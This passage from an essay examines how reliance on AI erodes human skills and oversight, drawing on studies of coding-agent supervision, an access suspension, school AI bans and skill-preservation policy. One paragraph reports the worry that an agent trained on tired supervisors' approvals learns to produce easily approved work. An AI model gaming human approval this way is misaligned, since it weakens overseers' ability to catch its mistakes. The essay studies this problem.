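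People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience of working with agents made no detectable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern suggests that people learn to supervise a task by doing it themselves rather than by delegating it. Obvious mistakes made participants more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between.

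Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still be careless about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often let it take at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents were more likely to approve actions this way, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more requests. Supervising an agent may also be less restful than people expect. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which used brain recordings, found that using a coding agent did not reduce people's mental load and that they lost interest in how the project turned out.

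Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the decline could reinforce itself if a company trains its agent on users' approvals, because tired supervisors will reward work that is easy to approve and the agent will produce more of it. However, they ran no trial, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight consists of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. Developers may be more careful with code they will have to maintain for years than with an artificial task.

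Someone who is indifferent to the loss could also argue that better agents make up for worse supervisors. Suppose an agent makes a hidden mistake in 5% of 1,000 tasks and its supervisors catch 39% of the mistakes, so about 30 get through. The agent then improves until it makes mistakes in only 1% of tasks, while its supervisors lose so much skill that they catch only 10% of them, so 9 get through. With these invented figures, users are better off unless each remaining mistake does more than about three times as much damage. That could happen, because a better agent gets harder tasks and wider permissions. Thousands of organisations that use the same model may also get the same mistake on the same day.

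### What happens when access stops?

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody until July 1. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. It could happen again, because the government's present arrangements are a licensing system in practice, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

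Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among customers, but the only measurement of how the suspension affected their work seems to be in Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). She compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. Her main measure was the share of proposed code changes accepted into a project within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The Fable 5 users proposed about as many changes a day during the suspension as before the model came out.

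This result is very weak evidence about dependence. The programmers had used Fable 5 for three days, which is hardly long enough to forget anything. When they lost it for less than three weeks, most of them went back to Opus 4.8, which was somewhat worse but still very good. The measure was also insensitive, because programmers had accepted 95% of a sample of the changes themselves, so worse code could have gone in just as easily.

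Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 comes closer to a test of losing AI. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the ban. In a later analysis of more programmers, they found that the less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so again nobody had depended on it for long. The Finnish accountants who lost their software after more than a decade are still better evidence of the effects of long dependence.

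Organisations can protect themselves against losing one AI supplier without preserving any human skill. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarantees of access, and models with downloadable weights, which an organisation can run on its own computers. A hospital with a second AI system in reserve needs fewer doctors who can work without AI. Such backups often cost less than maintaining human skills, and may be enough for routine work. They fail if both systems make the same mistake, or if a power cut or cyberattack stops both. A hospital could find out how well it would cope without AI by switching it off for a day, with extra staff on duty.

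### Do institutions listen to people they don't need?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the institutions that govern them even if AI were always right and always available. People influence institutions deliberately, through votes, purchases and protests, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government treats these people badly enough, it loses revenue, or its officials and soldiers stop following orders.

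As AI becomes able to do more of this work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI could do faster or more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but together they give institutions less reason to look after people, and losses in one part of society make losses in another harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, while citizens who pay less tax have less leverage over their government. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humanity permanently unable to steer its own future, even if no AI system seizes power.

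The closest historical comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people, so on this theory they should be less responsive to their citizens. Michael Ross concluded in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, although pensioners vote in large numbers and have working relatives.

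Critics of the argument say that people could keep control by owning AI instead of competing with it. Shareholders influence a company without working there, and AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. These critics think the real danger is that a few people will own or command the AI, which is an older and more familiar problem. That seems right if AI is obedient and widely owned. But ownership is a legal right that a government has to enforce, so it protects people less well if the government no longer needs them. An obedient AI adviser might also tell each company to keep replacing its staff, because doing so would benefit that company.

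The theory is about a world where AI can replace people in nearly every role, which is still some way off in late 2026. It also implies that staff who keep in practice but whom nobody needs have little bargaining power. Preserving their skills helps mainly by making it possible to switch the AI off. A government that knows its tax office could still function without AI can refuse a supplier's terms, and so can a hospital that knows it could manage without AI.

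### Regular practice without AI

A lost skill is easier to recover while there are still people who learned it without AI, because they can relearn it faster than beginners and teach others. Societies have perhaps a few decades to reverse a loss in professions such as law and medicine, and much less time in programming, where careers are shorter and AI use is already heavy.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. Practice maintains skills, and how much people need depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to spot abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. American rules now reflect this difference. A pilot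 can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but may not fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity.

Practising without AI takes time and leads to some extra mistakes. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a tumour. Its doctors find 94 of the tumours with AI and would find 90 without it. If they read one scan in ten unaided, they will miss about one more tumour every two and a half years. They could avoid most of that harm by recording their own opinion first and then running the AI on the same scan. This would add three minutes to each of 1,000 scans, or 50 hours a year. The hospital, and ultimately patients or taxpayers, would pay for that time, but it is not a large sum for keeping a department's judgement in use.

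People may not practise a skill even when they are supposed to, and airline pilots are an example. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents reported that many airlines discourage or prohibit flying by hand with passengers on board, and that pilots avoid it because the aircraft's data recorders might flag an untidy approach. The least experienced pilots practise least. The European regulator, EASA, encourages airlines to provide practice but doesn't require it, and is more cautious than its American counterpart about practice on ordinary flights. That caution is reasonable because passengers bear the risk, but it leaves pilots to practise in simulators, which can't reproduce fatigue, busy traffic or real surprise.

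### Tools that make people think first

A tool can prompt the user for an answer before giving its own, or explain the idea and leave the user to finish. The trials with programmers and school pupils suggest that this kind of help harms learning less than a finished answer does. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that explain things as they work, so that developers pick up some of what they used to learn by searching for a solution themselves.

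However, detailed explanations can tire people out and make them more inclined to accept whatever the AI recommends, according to evidence reviewed in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026). Mitchell and colleagues favour having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, because seeing the AI's answer first tends to anchor their own. They concede that users may dislike systems that require this.

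That dislike is the main drawback, and it affects AI companies as well as users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), explains that companies train their models largely on what users prefer in the moment. A user who gets a quick, complete answer rates it highly, but her rating doesn't measure whether she can do the task herself a year later. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after AI had made them more productive. A company that made its assistant more demanding could lose customers to one that didn't, so the pressure to do so will probably have to come from buyers. A school system or a hospital group can require such a feature in its contract, while someone who uses a chatbot at home can only choose to switch it on.

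### Training posts, standards and public knowledge

When AI does the work that used to pay for a junior's training, someone else has to pay or the training stops. In the earlier example of a law firm whose AI did 70% of a trained lawyer's work, training a junior cost more than it brought in. A subsidy worth less than three months of a trained lawyer's output would have covered the difference. The state could provide the money, or a profession could collect it from all its firms, so that firms that train nobody would help pay for the training they benefit from.

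Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their payroll to fund apprenticeships. The number of people starting one fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and employers shifted towards higher-level courses and older staff. A subsidy for juniors would therefore have to require that they are new to the profession, do some work without AI, and get time with an expert. Even then, subsidising a post under a poor teacher may not be worth the money.

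Professional standards could help firms that want to preserve skills but fear losing business to rivals that don't. If every auditor must pass a test without AI to renew her licence, no firm gains by skipping the practice. Pilots' licences already work this way, though the aviation studies show that pilots can meet the rules and still be rusty. Standards for teams are rarer, but a regulator could require hospitals to rehearse AI outages and test their staff with planted errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They may have improved partly because they knew the set-up better, but this kind of feedback is easy to provide.

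Planted errors are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers used the results in pay reviews, staff would have good reason to resist, and might behave like the pilots who keep the autopilot on to protect their records. The standards would mean fees, extra time and higher prices for members and clients. A profession could also use the standards to keep out cheaper competitors, including AI services that would help people who can't afford a lawyer.

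Most contributors to public knowledge have no employer to pay them for the work, so it needs a different kind of support. Governments could fund people to maintain it, as Germany has done for some widely used open-source software since 2022, or charge AI companies that train on it. It would be better to pay people to check answers and write up faults that AI models fail to resolve than to pay for each contribution, which would be a mistake now that AI can produce a plausible one in seconds. Nobody has shown that such payments would replace what volunteers used to contribute, and some volunteers may resent working beside people who are paid.

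### The school bans of 2026

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. According to Education Week, New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles has a moratorium for all students. Children who can't hand an essay to AI have to write it themselves, at an age when they are still learning how. The bans cost the districts little, but students lose whatever good AI teaching would have given them. The trial in Sierra Leone suggests this loss could be large in some classrooms. Students whose families pay for AI tutoring at home will lose less.

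The Los Angeles ban covers high-school students but the New York ban does not, so researchers could compare how these students' unaided writing and mathematics change in the two cities from before the bans to a year or two after. Both bans cover younger students, so any difference in how their skills change would give some idea of how much the cities differ for other reasons. Researchers would need test results from before the bans took effect, and the districts would have to keep testing in the same way.

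AI use at home will make the effect of a ban harder to measure. Suppose a ban reduces the share of students who get AI to do their homework from 60% to 40%, and average scores rise by 2 points. If the ban affects only the scores of students who stopped, they gain about 10 points each on average (2 ÷ 0.2), so the 2-point rise understates how much AI affected them. But this calculation needs accurate figures on home use, and students have reason to hide it.

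When Los Angeles ends its moratorium, it could run a large randomised trial at little extra cost by readmitting AI to some schools, chosen by lottery, a year before the others. It could also test different rules, such as allowing AI only in teacher-led lessons. Students should take some tests with AI and some without it, because a ban might preserve their writing skills but leave them worse at judging what a chatbot tells them.

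### Which skills are worth keeping?

It would be impossible to preserve every skill, and a waste of effort to try. For a skill that matters mainly as a backup, a rough rule is that practice is worth its cost if

p × H > C

where p is the chance in a given year that people will need the skill unaided, H is the extra harm if nobody has it, and C is the yearly cost of keeping it up. If a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an outage that would do $2 million more harm without trained staff, it should be willing to spend up to $200,000 a year on keeping them trained. Long division in an accounts office fails this test, because a spare calculator makes p close to zero.

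The rule leaves out how long a skill takes to relearn. People can safely let a skill lapse if they can relearn it in a few days and the emergency will wait that long, but a skill that takes ten years to learn needs a continuous line of teachers. The rule also leaves out that some skills are the basis of others, as writing essays is for judging arguments. And the ability to check AI's work is worth more than its value in emergencies, because people need it every day.

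Not everyone in a group has to keep every skill, but if only a few do, they may be absent when needed. Suppose 5 of a department's 20 doctors can work without AI, and four doctors are on duty at a time. If the rota ignores who has the skill, about 28% of shifts will have none of the five. With 10 such doctors, the figure drops to about 4%. A manager who knew which doctors had the skill could cover every shift with five, which is much cheaper than training five more.

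When a loss affects only one person, such as someone who no longer writes her own letters, the choice should be hers. When it affects others, it is harder to say who should decide, because the people who know most about a skill also have an interest in it. Doctors can judge which abilities matter in a crisis, but may overrate the ones they are proud of. Employers pay for practice immediately and may never see the benefit. AI companies gain when people depend on AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies should adopt technology selectively and under democratic control, and treat AI as a commons. This is part of the paper's case against economic growth as a goal, but one can support public control over how hospitals and courts use AI without opposing growth.

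Professions could sensibly propose which skills to protect, while the people who would fund that protection and those it would put at risk vote on whether to accept the expense and risk. Juniors should also have a say, since they have the most to lose if they never learn the skills and the least power in most professions. Voters might reject the experts' proposals. If a medical council wanted doctors to read one scan in ten without AI, it would have to tell patients, and many would probably ask for the AI.
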